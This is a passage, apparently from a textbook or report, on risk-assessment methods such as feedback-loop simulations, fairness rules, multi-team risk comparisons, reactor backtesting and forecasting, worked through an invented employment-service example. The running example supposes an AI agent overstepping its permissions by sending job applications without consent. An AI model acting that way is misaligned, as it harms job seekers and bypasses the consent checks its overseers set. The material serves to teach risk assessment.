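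## Simulating harm that builds up over years

The chain of steps for Risk B ends in an event that either happens within the year or does not, but Risk A has no such event. Its harm may build up over a sequence of lists even when each list is acceptable on its own. To estimate that harm, an assessor needs a model that uses the result of each round as an input to the next.

Kolt and colleagues call such loops performative prediction. A prediction supports a decision that changes the outcome the system was meant to predict. They also describe a newer version in which language models write text that ends up in public data, developers train later models on that data, and errors can compound from one generation to the next.

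### A small model of Risk A

A model of a slow harm needs five parts. The figures for Risk A are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Part | In Risk A |
|---|---|
| State: what carries over between rounds | The group's share of the top ten places, which starts at 20%, the same as its share of qualified applicants |
| Decision rule | The system fills the lists according to that share |
| Human response | Employers are 2% less likely to pick a member of the group than another candidate on the same list |
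| Update | The service retrains the system on the picks every month |
| Outcome measure | The group's share of places after one, three and five years |

If s is the group's share of places, its share of picks is

p = 0.98s / (0.98s + 1 − s)

and its share of places in the following month is

s′ = w × p + (1 − w) × 0.20

The weight w is how much the new ranking depends on past picks. The rest of the ranking depends on qualifications, which are as good in this group as in any other, so that part pulls the group's share back towards 20%.

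| Time since the start | Only picks count (w = 1) | Picks count for 90% (w = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| 1 year | 16.4% | 18.0% |
| 3 years | 10.8% | 17.4% |
| 5 years | 6.9% | 17.4% |

In the first month, the group loses about three places in every hundred lists under either version, and the two could not be told apart in an audit. After five years, the group's loss has levelled off in one version, while in the other it has lost about two-thirds of its visibility. If only picks counted, the group's share would have nearly halved during the three years in which the service recorded no serious harm.

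### A network in which visibility attracts links

Kondor and colleagues simulate a similar loss of visibility in a professional network. Their artificial network has 2,000 people, 30% of them in a minority. Both groups have a homophily of 0.7, a moderate preference for links within one's own group. They rank people with PageRank, which puts people near the top if many others link to them, especially those who rank highly themselves.

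In every round, the simulation rewires five random links to new targets, choosing highly ranked people more often, and then recalculates the ranking. Averaged over ten runs, the minority's share of the top 10% fell from 23.4% to 21.8% in 60 rounds. Kondor and colleagues also measured how far down the ranking one has to go before the minority makes up 30% of the people included. This took the top 56% at the start and the top 71% at the end.

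These two measures give very different impressions of the same change. The minority lost about three of the 200 places in the top 10%, but a reader has to go 300 places further down the ranking before the minority's cumulative share reaches 30%. That share probably changes very slowly at that depth, so a small shift in the ranking moves the 30% point a long way. An assessor should report both figures, along with the starting position. Of the final shortfall of 8.2 percentage points in the top 10%, 6.6 were there in the first ranking and the loop added 1.6.

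The simulation cannot be used to estimate how fast this would happen, because a round has no set length in calendar time. Sixty rounds could be two months or five years, depending on whether a round is a day or a month. The rewiring rule is an assumption. Kondor and colleagues base it on evidence that ranking positions influence what people click on and which information they follow, but that evidence does not establish how strongly rank attracts new links in any particular network. An assessor who adapted the model for the employment service should also run a version in which new links do not depend on rank, and compare the two versions to measure the ranking's contribution.

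### How patrol records run away from the crime rate

Predictive policing systems use past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Officers mostly find crime where they patrol, and the system learns from what they find. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains this cycle with a model of coloured balls in an urn.

Suppose an officer visits one of two districts each day. The chance of finding a crime on a visit is 10% in district A and 11% in district B. An urn holds one ball for every recorded crime, coloured by district. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to that district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

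If patrols matched crime, district B would get 52.4% of them. But when B has 52.4% of the balls, it supplies 54.8% of the new ones, because it has more patrols and more crime per patrol. With 60% of the balls it supplies 62.3% of the new ones, and with 90% it supplies 90.8%. Its share of new balls is always higher than its share of old ones, so the urn never settles at the correct split. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run B gets every patrol.

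Even if the districts have equal crime rates, the long-run split is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the initial records. If each district starts with ten records, the final split will typically miss the correct 50% by about 11 percentage points, and further patrolling will not correct it.

The proof doesn't show how fast the drift happens. With rates of 10% and 11% and ten balls each at the start, the average path reaches 90% only when the urn holds some 350 billion balls, a number no police force would reach in practice. The drift is faster when the rates are further apart or when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues included both in a simulation based on drug crime in Oakland, California, where two districts had estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. The busier district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days practically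 all of them were going there.

They also tested the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial system, in simulated years of patrols. Its patrol allocations varied widely from run to run and did not converge on the correct split. Including crimes reported by residents, which do not depend on patrols, weakened the feedback loop but did not remove it.

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting for this by discarding more records from the places where the system sends officers most often. Suppose two districts have the same 10% daily crime rate, but an officer spends 90 days in one and 10 in the other, and so finds nine crimes in the first and one in the second. Keeping 10% of the records from the first district and 90% from the second leaves an expected 0.9 records from each. With this filter, PredPol's allocations varied around the correct ratio, though they remained noisy. The correction assumes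 that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, so it may fail if they search some neighbourhoods more aggressively than others.

Hiring systems have the same gap in their data, because employers cannot pick candidates they never see. The employment service could adjust by counting picks per appearance on a list instead of total picks. In the small model with w = 1, the group's share would then stay at 19.7%. This stops the loss from compounding but does not remove the employers' 2% preference, which needs a different remedy.

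### Fairness rules with delayed effects

An obvious remedy for Risk A is a rule that both groups must appear equally often. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, examined what such rules do to a group after the decision, using bank loans as their main example. In their simulation, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points if the borrower repays and falls by 150 after a default. For someone who repays with probability ρ, the expected change is

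75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

This is positive only if ρ is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs ρ to be at least 80%, so left alone it would refuse every loan that is likely to hurt the borrower.

Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to both groups at the same rate. Suppose that without this rule, the bank would lend to 20 members of the poorer group, each with a 90% chance of repaying. Together they can expect to gain 1,050 credit-score points. To match its lending rate in the other group, the bank adds 30 people with a 50% chance of repaying, who together can expect to lose 1,125 points. The group's average score is therefore expected to fall, even though the bank followed the rule and more of the group's members got loans.

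Liu and colleagues found this effect with about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003. Parity lowered the average score of black borrowers when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when the multiple was ten. At that multiple, the bank was so cautious with everyone that the common approval rate stayed low. A different rule, which equalises approval rates among people who would repay, lowered the average in neither case, though Liu and colleagues show that it can under other conditions.

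These results do not show that fairness rules are harmful in general. If the bank underestimates how well the poorer group repays, it lends that group too little, and parity becomes more likely to help. The model covers only one round of lending and treats a refusal as harmless. That assumption would be wrong for job seekers, whose prospects may get worse with every month out of work. Liu and colleagues say their formula can include such harm, and in Risk A including it would favour the rule.

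Later researchers have tried to make the system itself account for delayed effects. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that keeps the probability of returning a solution with an unfair long-term effect below a limit the user chooses. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that methods of this type estimate the delayed effect from data on what later happened. The employment service could therefore use them for effects that appear within its three years of records, but not for effects that take thirty years to appear.

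The closest published model to Risk A concerns a public employment service that decides which job seekers get help. *Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers* (Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues, 2022) takes the idea from an Austrian system that sorts people by their chances of finding work. In the model, each person has two skills, and one group is weaker on average in the second. Employers see both skills, but the service sees only the first. The service can improve its predictions by using group membership as a clue to the second skill, but it then treats equally skilled people differently.

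*Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024), which summarises the work, reports that the gap between the groups was smaller at the end of the simulation, even though the predictor was biased, but that the system remained unfair to individuals. An assessor therefore has to choose the outcome measure before running a model like this, since the same run can count as a success or a failure depending on the measure. The population was synthetic, and Scher and colleagues conclude that assessing such a system in the real world requires carefully modelling the labour market around it.

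### Evidence from current systems

Researchers have recently begun studying systems closer to real deployment, though few can follow a deployment for years. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studies hiring algorithms from the company pymetrics that employers used. It finds both adverse impact and systemic rejection, in which every algorithm that assesses an applicant rejects them. Because these algorithms always give the same answer to the same input, the researchers could calculate how 939 applicants would have fared under 495 models. No applicant was rejected by all 495, but it took 25 models for the share of applicants rejected by every model to fall below 0.1%.

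That study describes a single period, but the employment service could use its method to measure change. It would save every monthly version of its ranking model and run the same 1,000 applicant profiles through each. Because the profiles stay the same, any fall in the minority group's rank would have to come from the system and not from a change in who applies. Repeated audits of live rankings do not separate these two causes.

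Experiments with language models suggest that a loop can continue after its cause is removed. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a panel of language-model agents makes hiring decisions over several rounds. The researchers instructed one agent to show a stereotyped bias for two rounds. The bias quickly spread to the rest of the panel and persisted after they removed the instruction. Because the experiment covers rounds of a panel's work rather than years in a labour market, it shows that such persistence is possible but provides little evidence of how fast Risk A would develop.

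The small model behaves similarly if the employers lose their preference entirely after a year. If only picks count, the group's share stays at 16.4% permanently, because the system keeps reproducing the share it last learned. If picks count for 90%, the share rises from 18.0% to 19.4% within another year. Training employers to be fairer would therefore stop the decline in both versions, but the group would regain lost share only in the second.

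Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) show in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* how a comparison at a single date can mislead. They simulated recommender systems using the purchase histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. At each step, a user follows a recommendation with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses independently. The system retrains at regular intervals.

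When Barlacchi and colleagues held the adoption rate fixed and followed users over time, the variety of things users consumed fell under every recommender and in both datasets. Yet at the end of the runs, users with a higher adoption rate could appear to consume a wider variety than others, which looks like a benefit of recommendations. Both findings would be true if, for example, variety fell from 40 categories to 30 among light users of recommendations and from 50 to 38 among heavy users. Heavy users would still finish with more variety, even though it had fallen in both groups. Comparing regions that use the employment service's rankings a lot with regions that use them little could mislead in the same way.

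The cause of the decline is less certain. Barlacchi and colleagues report that the adoption rate mainly affects the level of variety and not its long-term direction. If variety falls whether people follow few recommendations or many, part of the decline may come from the rule for independent choices, in which 80% of the options are already popular with everyone or with that user.

Some of this work studies offline effects. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (2026) simulates four large US cities in which recommenders learn from the visits they encourage. It examines whether people of different incomes still meet and whether venues without visitors disappear. It also notes that regulators have begun to require platforms to assess systemic risks, but that methods for assessing such long-term effects are still lacking.

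### Agents, stocks and field experiments

The small model of Risk A is an example of system dynamics, in which an analyst describes a system by a few total quantities, called stocks, and the flows that change them. Such a model fits on a page, runs instantly and makes the loop easy to see, but it works with averages. Suppose half the employers have no preference and the other half are 4% less likely to pick a member of the group. The average is still 2%. But if the system learns each employer's taste separately and counts only picks, the group's share after five years is 20% on the first half's lists and only 2.1% on the second half's. The overall share is 11.1%, compared with the 6.9% that the model gave using the average preference.

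An agent-based model can represent this because it simulates each employer and job seeker separately, with individual traits and rules. Scher and colleagues used one. Such a model needs more rules, and somebody has to justify each of them. A recent variant replaces the rules with a language model. In *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (2026), a simulated worker receives a description of how AI is affecting the job and replies "resist", "migrate", "upgrade" or "exit". The replies can adapt to changes in the environment, but the assumption about human behaviour is then inside the language model, where an assessor cannot read it. Only a comparison with real workers would show whether it is reasonable.

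A long-running field experiment needs no such assumption, because it measures how real people respond. The service could choose half its regions at random and train their rankings on picks per appearance, leaving the other half as they are. In the small model with w = 1, the two halves would differ by about three percentage points after a year. If the employers' preference were a tenth as strong, the difference would be about a third of a point, which ordinary differences between regions could easily hide. It would take more than eight years to reach three points, and meanwhile the service would knowingly leave half its regions exposed to the harm. Employers who recruit across regional borders would also blur the comparison.

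Barlacchi and colleagues add that experiments on real platforms depend on the platforms' policies and usually cover short periods. They also cite large studies with conflicting results. One found no short-term effect of filter bubbles on political attitudes, while another found that chains of recommendations led people to more extreme content. For a harm that takes decades, it seems best to measure the employers' response in a short experiment and extend the results with a simulation.

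### Whether simulations only return their assumptions

One objection to simulation is that the results follow from the author's assumptions. Kondor and colleagues started with a minority that ranks low and a rule that favours people who rank high, so it is not surprising that the minority fell further. An assessor who wanted Risk A to look harmless could set w to 0.5, and the group's share would settle at 19.7%. Barlacchi and colleagues cite work in which replacing one model of human choice with another significantly changed the predicted diversity.

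The objection is right that no simulation can prove its own rules hold in the world. Paz accepts this, and recommends agent-based models and system dynamics for testing regulation because they can reveal unintended consequences, rather than for prediction. Even a few simple rules can have consequences that are hard to foresee. Few people would guess that when two districts have crime rates of 10% and 11%, every patrol can end up in one of them, or that a biased predictor can narrow the gap between two groups.

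A simulation also helps the assessor find which assumptions deserve attention. In the small model with w = 0.9, halving the employers' preference makes the group's share settle at 18.6% instead of 17.4%. Raising w has a much larger effect. The share settles at 12.8% when w is 0.97 and at 7.0% when w is 0.99, and it keeps falling towards zero when w is 1. The service should therefore put most of its effort into measuring w. A later section covers sensitivity analysis, which tests assumptions in this way systematically.

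The system's operator can measure w without waiting for years. Its staff would train the ranking model twice on the same month of data, once with the real picks and once with the group's share of picks lowered by one percentage point. If the group's share of places is 0.9 points lower in the second version, w is 0.9. The test has to be precise, because knowing only that w is between 0.97 and 1 would leave the long-term outcome almost completely uncertain.

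The model could still lack an important mechanism even if the value of w were exact. For example, members of the group might stop applying after months without an interview. If placement officers report this, the assessor has to add it to the model, and the fixed 20% that pulled the group's share back up would then begin to fall.

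## Checking an estimate before any outcome is known

The employment service now has two estimates for Risk B. If the agent goes live, the chance of serious harm within a year is 0.6% assuming the steps are independent and 4.3% assuming they share a cause. An insurer who models floods can compare the model with flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI risk models have no such records to be compared with. The catastrophes being modeled have not happened, near misses are poorly documented, and waiting for the outcomes would defeat the purpose of the models.

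The service would also learn very little by waiting, since a year without serious harm would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.04. The assessor therefore has to look for mistakes in the estimate itself.

### Varying the inputs

In a sensitivity analysis, the assessor changes the inputs within their plausible ranges and sees whether the decision changes. Suppose the service would postpone the agent if the chance of serious harm in its first year were above 2%. The assessor varies each input between the values given by the optimist and the pessimist among the service's experts, and keeps the other inputs at their original values.

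| Input | Range | Chance of serious harm | Input value that brings the chance to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent oversteps | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.2% to 1.0% | 1.0 |
| Nobody catches it | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3% to 0.9% | 0.67 |
| Serious harm follows | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.3% to 0.9% | 0.33 |

Changing any one input alone would not alter the decision. Even if the agent were certain to overstep, the chance would only reach the limit. But if the pessimist is right about all three inputs, the chance is 2.25% and the service should postpone. The assessor therefore has to vary the inputs together as well as one at a time.

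The same thing happens in the small model of Risk A. Suppose the service would change how it trains the system if the minority group's share of top places were going to settle below 15%. With the original figures, the share settles at 17.4%. Doubling the employers' preference lowers it to 15.3%, and raising the weight of past picks from 0.9 to 0.95 lowers it to 15.1%. Both changes together lower it to 12.0%.

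An assessor can find out which input matters most by using Shapley values, which divide a difference among its causes. The assessor switches the inputs from the optimist's values to the pessimist's in every possible order and averages how much each switch adds to the result. The two experts' results for Risk B differ by 2.2 percentage points. Overstepping accounts for 0.87 points and the other two inputs for 0.67 each, so trial runs of the agent probably deserve funding first. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether this ranking of inputs stays the same with other experts' estimates. If it does, the model is internally coherent, but it may still describe the world inaccurately.

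An assessor who varied only the average probability of each step would not have found the 4.3% estimate, because the shared cause leaves those averages unchanged. Sensitivity analysis tests the numbers in a model, so it can reveal a missing step or connection only if somebody thinks to add one and runs the model again.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Another analyst might have built a different model from the start. To see how much this matters, an organisation can give several teams the same system and compare their results. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a European project that did this between 1998 and 2001. Seven teams assessed the same ammonia storage plant, including its tanks, pipelines, and loading equipment for ships and trucks. They received the same documents and could visit the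 site and ask the staff questions.

Six of the teams estimated how often each accident in a shared set would happen. Their answers differed by factors of up to about 25,000. Some of the reasons were trivial, such as the teams assuming lengths from 10 to 900 metres for the same pipe. The organisers then fixed the pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and the teams recalculated.

| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, first round | After fixing common inputs |
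|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch distribution pipe breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining differences as roughly one to two orders of magnitude, except for the truck's unloading arm. That is a fair summary for the pipes, but the estimates for the ship's arm still differed by a factor of several hundred, and those for the truck's tank had moved further apart.

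The large difference for the truck's arm came mostly from one team. It divided the accident into four causes: the arm itself breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. Failure data existed only for the first cause, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses largely determined its estimate. Without this team, the highest estimate would be 40 times the lowest. But an assessor should hesitate to discard the team's estimate, because a truck can drive off with the arm attached, and an estimate based only on how often arms break would leave that out. The five teams that roughly agreed may have been closer to the truth, or they may have omitted the same causes.

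The teams also disagreed about how far the harm would reach. For the rupture of a pressurised tank in unfavourable weather, they calculated the distance at which the gas would kill 1% of the people exposed for half an hour. The results ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres, so the size of a planner's safety zone would depend heavily on which team the authority had hired. For the refrigerated tank, the results differed partly because the teams interpreted "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some assumed that the whole contents would escape at once, while others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid.

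A single team could not have found most of this by examining its own uncertainty. Lauridsen and colleagues recall an earlier exercise in which individual teams' error ranges were significantly narrower than the spread of the teams' best estimates. If the same is true at the employment service, the assessor's simulated range of 0.01% to 1.3% for Risk B is too narrow.

There seems to be no equally thorough exercise for AI. The nearest equivalent is Murray and colleagues' comparison of human experts with a language model. Their totals could differ more than tenfold, even though both used the same model of the attack and the comparison tested only their inputs to it. Teams that each built their own model would probably disagree more. The service could try this with little effort by giving a second assessor the description of the agent and an exact definition of the harm, but not the first assessor's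 work.

Even teams that agree perfectly may share a mistake, which only a comparison with reality can reveal. Sometimes part of a model can be checked this way. ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III* describes an exercise in which 21 groups used their models to simulate ammonia releases from field trials of the 1980s and 1990s. This tests how well the models predict the spread of a gas cloud without needing a disaster, but it doesn't test how often tanks burst. For AI, Jackson and colleagues suggest using randomised trials in the same way. For example, a trial could measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers complete a challenge, and the result could be compared with that step in the risk model.

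### Agreement on what to do first

The six teams agreed much better about the order of the accidents than about their frequencies. In the first round, nearly all of them named similar accidents as the most likely, and all six put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely, although that rupture was the fourth most likely of eleven accidents in one team's recalculated figures. The seventh team, which counted how many independent barriers had to fail but did not estimate their reliability, ranked the accidents in almost the reverse order. It put the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship's unloading arm among the least likely.

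Many decisions require only a ranking of the options. Jackson and colleagues argue that even when two models give very different figures for yearly damage, the same measure can reduce it most in both. Here are three measures the service might take against Risk B, with invented effects under both of its models.

| Measure | Chance of serious harm if the steps are independent | If they share a cause |
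|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60% | 4.3% |
| Clearer instructions, so that the agent oversteps a quarter less often | 0.45% | 3.2% |
| Better consent check, so that half as many mistakes get through | 0.30% | 2.2% |
| Limit on users, which cuts the chance of overload from 30% to 5% | 0.02% | 0.7% |

The limit on users ranks first in both columns, so the service can choose it without deciding which model is right. If the models had ranked the measures differently, the assessor would have learned which assumption to investigate next.

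Agreement on the order does not help with every decision. Without any measure, the risk is below the service's 2% limit in one column and above it in the other, so whether the agent may go live as it is depends on which model is used. Jackson and colleagues therefore want stronger evidence, such as cautious upper estimates, when a model is used to enforce a threshold than when it only helps to choose between measures. The two models also share some assumptions. If most overstepping came from badly designed menus rather than overload, both would overestimate how much the limit on users reduces the risk.

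Averaging the models is another option. Weather forecasters do this with Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have predicted well. They can calculate those weights because they observe the weather every day. The service has no outcomes to calculate weights from, so any weights it chose for its two models would be another judgement. Showing both columns is more honest than showing one weighted figure, at least until the experiment with overloaded staff has tested the shared cause.

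### The reactor record

Nuclear power is one of the few fields where the results of probabilistic risk assessment can be compared with what happened later, which is called backtesting. Doubts about these results go back to at least 1978, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission declared that it did not regard the numerical estimates of overall risk in its 1975 Reactor Safety Study as reliable.

Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, compared predicted rates of core damage in newer reactor designs with the historical record. The probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for Areva's EPR reactor predicts core damage about once in 1.4 million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Westinghouse's figure for its AP1000 is about once in 2 million, and the Indian operator of two Russian-designed reactors gave once in 10 million. Commercial reactors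 had accumulated 15,247 reactor-years by the end of 2012, and Raju counted eight cases of core damage in that time, or one per 1,906 reactor-years.

The calculation assumes that accidents happen independently and at a constant rate. Raju starts by treating all rates as equally plausible and updates this with Bayes' theorem. If the claimed rate is λ₀, the experience is T reactor-years and n accidents have happened, the probability that the true rate is no higher than claimed is approximately

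(λ₀T)ⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)!

as long as λ₀T is small. For the EPR's figure, λ₀T is 0.011, so the claim implies about a hundredth of an accident where there were eight. The formula gives 5 × 10⁻²⁴. Raju warns against taking such numbers as precise, but no reasonable correction would make them large.

Sources disagree on how to count the accidents. One tsunami caused three reactors to melt down at Fukushima in 2011, and counting them as a single accident reduces the total to six. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* gives the industry's own count of three significant accidents in over 18,500 reactor-years, which leaves out smaller meltdowns that Raju includes. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* starts from ten core-melt events but notes that many were at experimental reactors and most happened in the industry's early years,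 so the rate depends heavily on the period chosen.

The choice of count hardly matters for the vendors' figures, because even with the industry's count, the chance of three or more accidents at the EPR's claimed rate would be less than one in two million. It matters a great deal for a more modest claim, such as one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, which is the NRC's ceiling for PRA estimates.

| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years per accident | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
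|---|---|---|---|
| Raju, each Fukushima reactor separately | 8 | 1,906 | 0.02% |
| Raju, Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 2,541 | 0.5% |
| World Nuclear Association | 3 | about 6,200 | 28% |

An analyst could use the first row to reject the claim of one in 10,000 or the last row to defend it. Anyone who plans to backtest an AI risk model should therefore write down what counts as an incident before any occur.

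A more serious objection is that the vendors' figures describe new designs, while the record comes from older reactors. Raju replies with a second calculation in which safety improves steadily, by up to a factor of 50 over the industry's history. The probability that the EPR's figure is right rises to 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is still negligible. But this result depends heavily on the assumed factor of 50. With that much improvement, the present accident rate would be about 1/12 of the historical average, while the EPR's figure is about 1/740 of it. The calculation is strong evidence that gradual improvement cannot explain the vendors' figures, but weaker evidence about a design with new safety systems, whose risk need not follow the trend of the old fleet.

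Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, reach a more favorable conclusion about PRA for existing reactors. They use precursors, which are events that could have developed into an accident but did not, and this gives them more data than counting meltdowns would. They find large improvements since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and a recent rate of core damage similar to PRA estimates. Despite this agreement, they consider PRA defective for measuring the overall level of risk and want to complement it with statistics. Their analysis covers mainly second-generation Western reactors, and it borrows elements of PRA, so the two results are not fully independent.

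Fukushima shows how a careful PRA can still greatly underestimate a risk. The site had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju calculates that if each had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing would be about one in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 at once. According to the National Academies, Japanese PRAs before the accident considered only events that began inside the plant and, apart from shared systems, analyzed one reactor at a time. Such an analysis could have been right about every pump and valve and still missed the accident. An estimate of Risk B has the same weakness if the assessor lists only causes inside the employment service.

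### How well people forecast

When the inputs come from experts, the assessor can also check the experts' past forecasts, though few cover a period as long as Risk A needs. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time for borders than for nuclear weapons. Before trusting a reputable expert's thirty-year forecast, the assessor therefore needs to know whether experts in that field have forecast better than other people.

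Forecasts about AI can be checked sooner, and some have been much too low. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's AI panel expected a score of 14% on a hard coding benchmark, but a model later scored 33%. An assessor who relied on that forecast might have overestimated how long a precondition such as "the agent can complete an application without help" would remain unmet.

The result of a single forecast is weak evidence about a forecaster. Suppose an expert gives ranges with 90% confidence, and 20 of the forecasts can now be checked. If the expert is well calibrated, about 18 outcomes should fall inside the ranges, and the chance that 14 or fewer do is only about 1%. Twenty forecasts are therefore enough to reveal serious overconfidence, provided they are independent. Forecasts about AI often are not, because one year of unexpectedly fast progress can make all of them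 too low.

Forecasts can also overestimate. *Risk Forecasting in the Light of Big Data* (2021) describes Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from what people searched for. It persistently overestimated flu and predicted more than twice the share of doctor's visits for flu-like illness that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported, arguably because Google had changed its own search algorithm. Correcting every forecast upwards because AI experts have been too cautious would have made this one worse. The error could be detected because official flu figures are published regularly, whereas nobody publishes a yearly figure for how many people an unauthorised job application has harmed.

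Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records across many subjects, might replace some of the specialists. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in their workshop thought some superforecasters could compete with specialists on certain tasks, but doubted whether they could do so on technical questions such as how much a language model helps with one step of a cyber attack. ForecastBench, a project that compares people's forecasts with those of AI systems, does not yet cover such questions.

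A good record of forecasting AI capabilities is also little evidence that someone can forecast harm. A forecaster who predicts benchmark scores well may have no idea how often recruiters phone applicants' managers. For Risk B, a record of predicting which of the service's upgrades would go live on time would support the 0.6 for deployment, but not the other three probabilities.

### When the analysis is less reliable than its answer

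Suppose a consultant examines the agent's safeguards and concludes that the chance of a catastrophic failure is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a figure at face value. The consultant has calculated the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability the service needs is

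P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Ord and colleagues put the chance that the argument is flawed at one in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed at one in 1,000 as well. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe still happens is then just under one in a billion, while the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the consultant's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

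*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist, speaking about the safety of particle colliders, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the calculated risk were that small, the total would still be one in a million, given the same two figures for a flawed argument.

To support the one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues begin with the rate at which journals retract papers. In a large biomedical database the raw rate was about 6 in 100,000, but according to one statistical model it would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They consider retractions a lower limit because many flawed papers are never retracted. Calculation errors also add to the chance of a flaw. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on them. If an argument has 30 steps,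 each with a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%.

None of these rates measures exactly what the formula requires, which is the chance of a flaw that undermines the conclusion. In samples from two leading journals, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. A rounding error rarely makes a catastrophe more likely, so it would be wrong to combine 11% with a one-in-1,000 risk, which would raise the consultant's estimate to about one in 9,000. The assessor has to use the same definition of a flaw when estimating how common flaws are and how much risk they carry, because a broader definition makes flaws more common but less dangerous on average.

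The other one-in-1,000, the risk if the argument fails, has even less support. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it, so they calculate how low it would have to be for the overall risk to be acceptable. In their collider example, an accident would kill 6.5 billion people. If society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. The physicists would then need a reason to believe it is that low.

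Finding a flaw in a safety argument does not show that the danger is real. An American collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a gap in its safety case. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be here to notice if it had not. After the researchers corrected the argument, their limit on the risk was one in a trillion a year, lower than the earlier limit of two in a billion.

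A mistake in an ordinary estimate might equally well have made it too high or too low, but almost any replacement for an estimate of one in a billion would be larger. Ord and colleagues also deny that their argument would forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. They reply, much as Hansson does, that without a mechanism by which dropping the pencil could end the world, holding on to it is just as likely to do so. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the consultant's figure should stand, the remaining 10% raises the estimate to about one in 10 million.

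This calculation changes little for many AI risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the probabilities of disaster people claim for AI are very far from tiny. Adding one in a million for a possible flaw makes no practical difference to an estimate of 1%. The calculation matters most when somebody multiplies the failure probabilities of several safeguards and presents the tiny product as proof of safety.

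A specific doubt can still matter for larger estimates. If the assessor thinks the steps in Risk B are equally likely to be independent or to share a cause, the formula gives (0.6% + 4.3%) / 2, or about 2.5%, which is above the service's 2% limit. The 4.3% comes from the second model, so the assessor does not have to guess what the risk would be if the argument failed.

A second, independent argument can reduce the effect of a possible flaw in the first. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, both are flawed in one case in a million, and the total probability of the consultant's catastrophe falls to about two in a billion. But if half the possible flaws lie in an assumption that both arguments share, the second argument only halves the total, to about one in two million. Ord and colleagues also recommend appointing a separate team to argue that the danger is real.

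They also suggest checking what the same argument implies about smaller, more common events. The chain for Risk B gives the agent a 30% chance of trying to overstep within a year. If the consent check blocks five unauthorised applications in the first week, that figure is almost certainly too low, and the service can correct the estimate before anyone has lost a job.

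## Choosing when no single probability can be defended

The employment service's managers must decide whether and how to deploy the agent, although p, its chance of doing serious harm in its first year of use, could be 0.6% (if the steps are independent) or 4.3% (if they share a cause). They can give the agent full permission to send applications, stage the permissions by starting with a small group of volunteers, or not deploy it. The payoffs below are invented, cover one year, and put money and harm to people on a single scale.

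| Option | If serious harm occurs | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | −1,000 | +20 |
| Staged permissions | −150 | +10 |
| No deployment | 0 | 0 |

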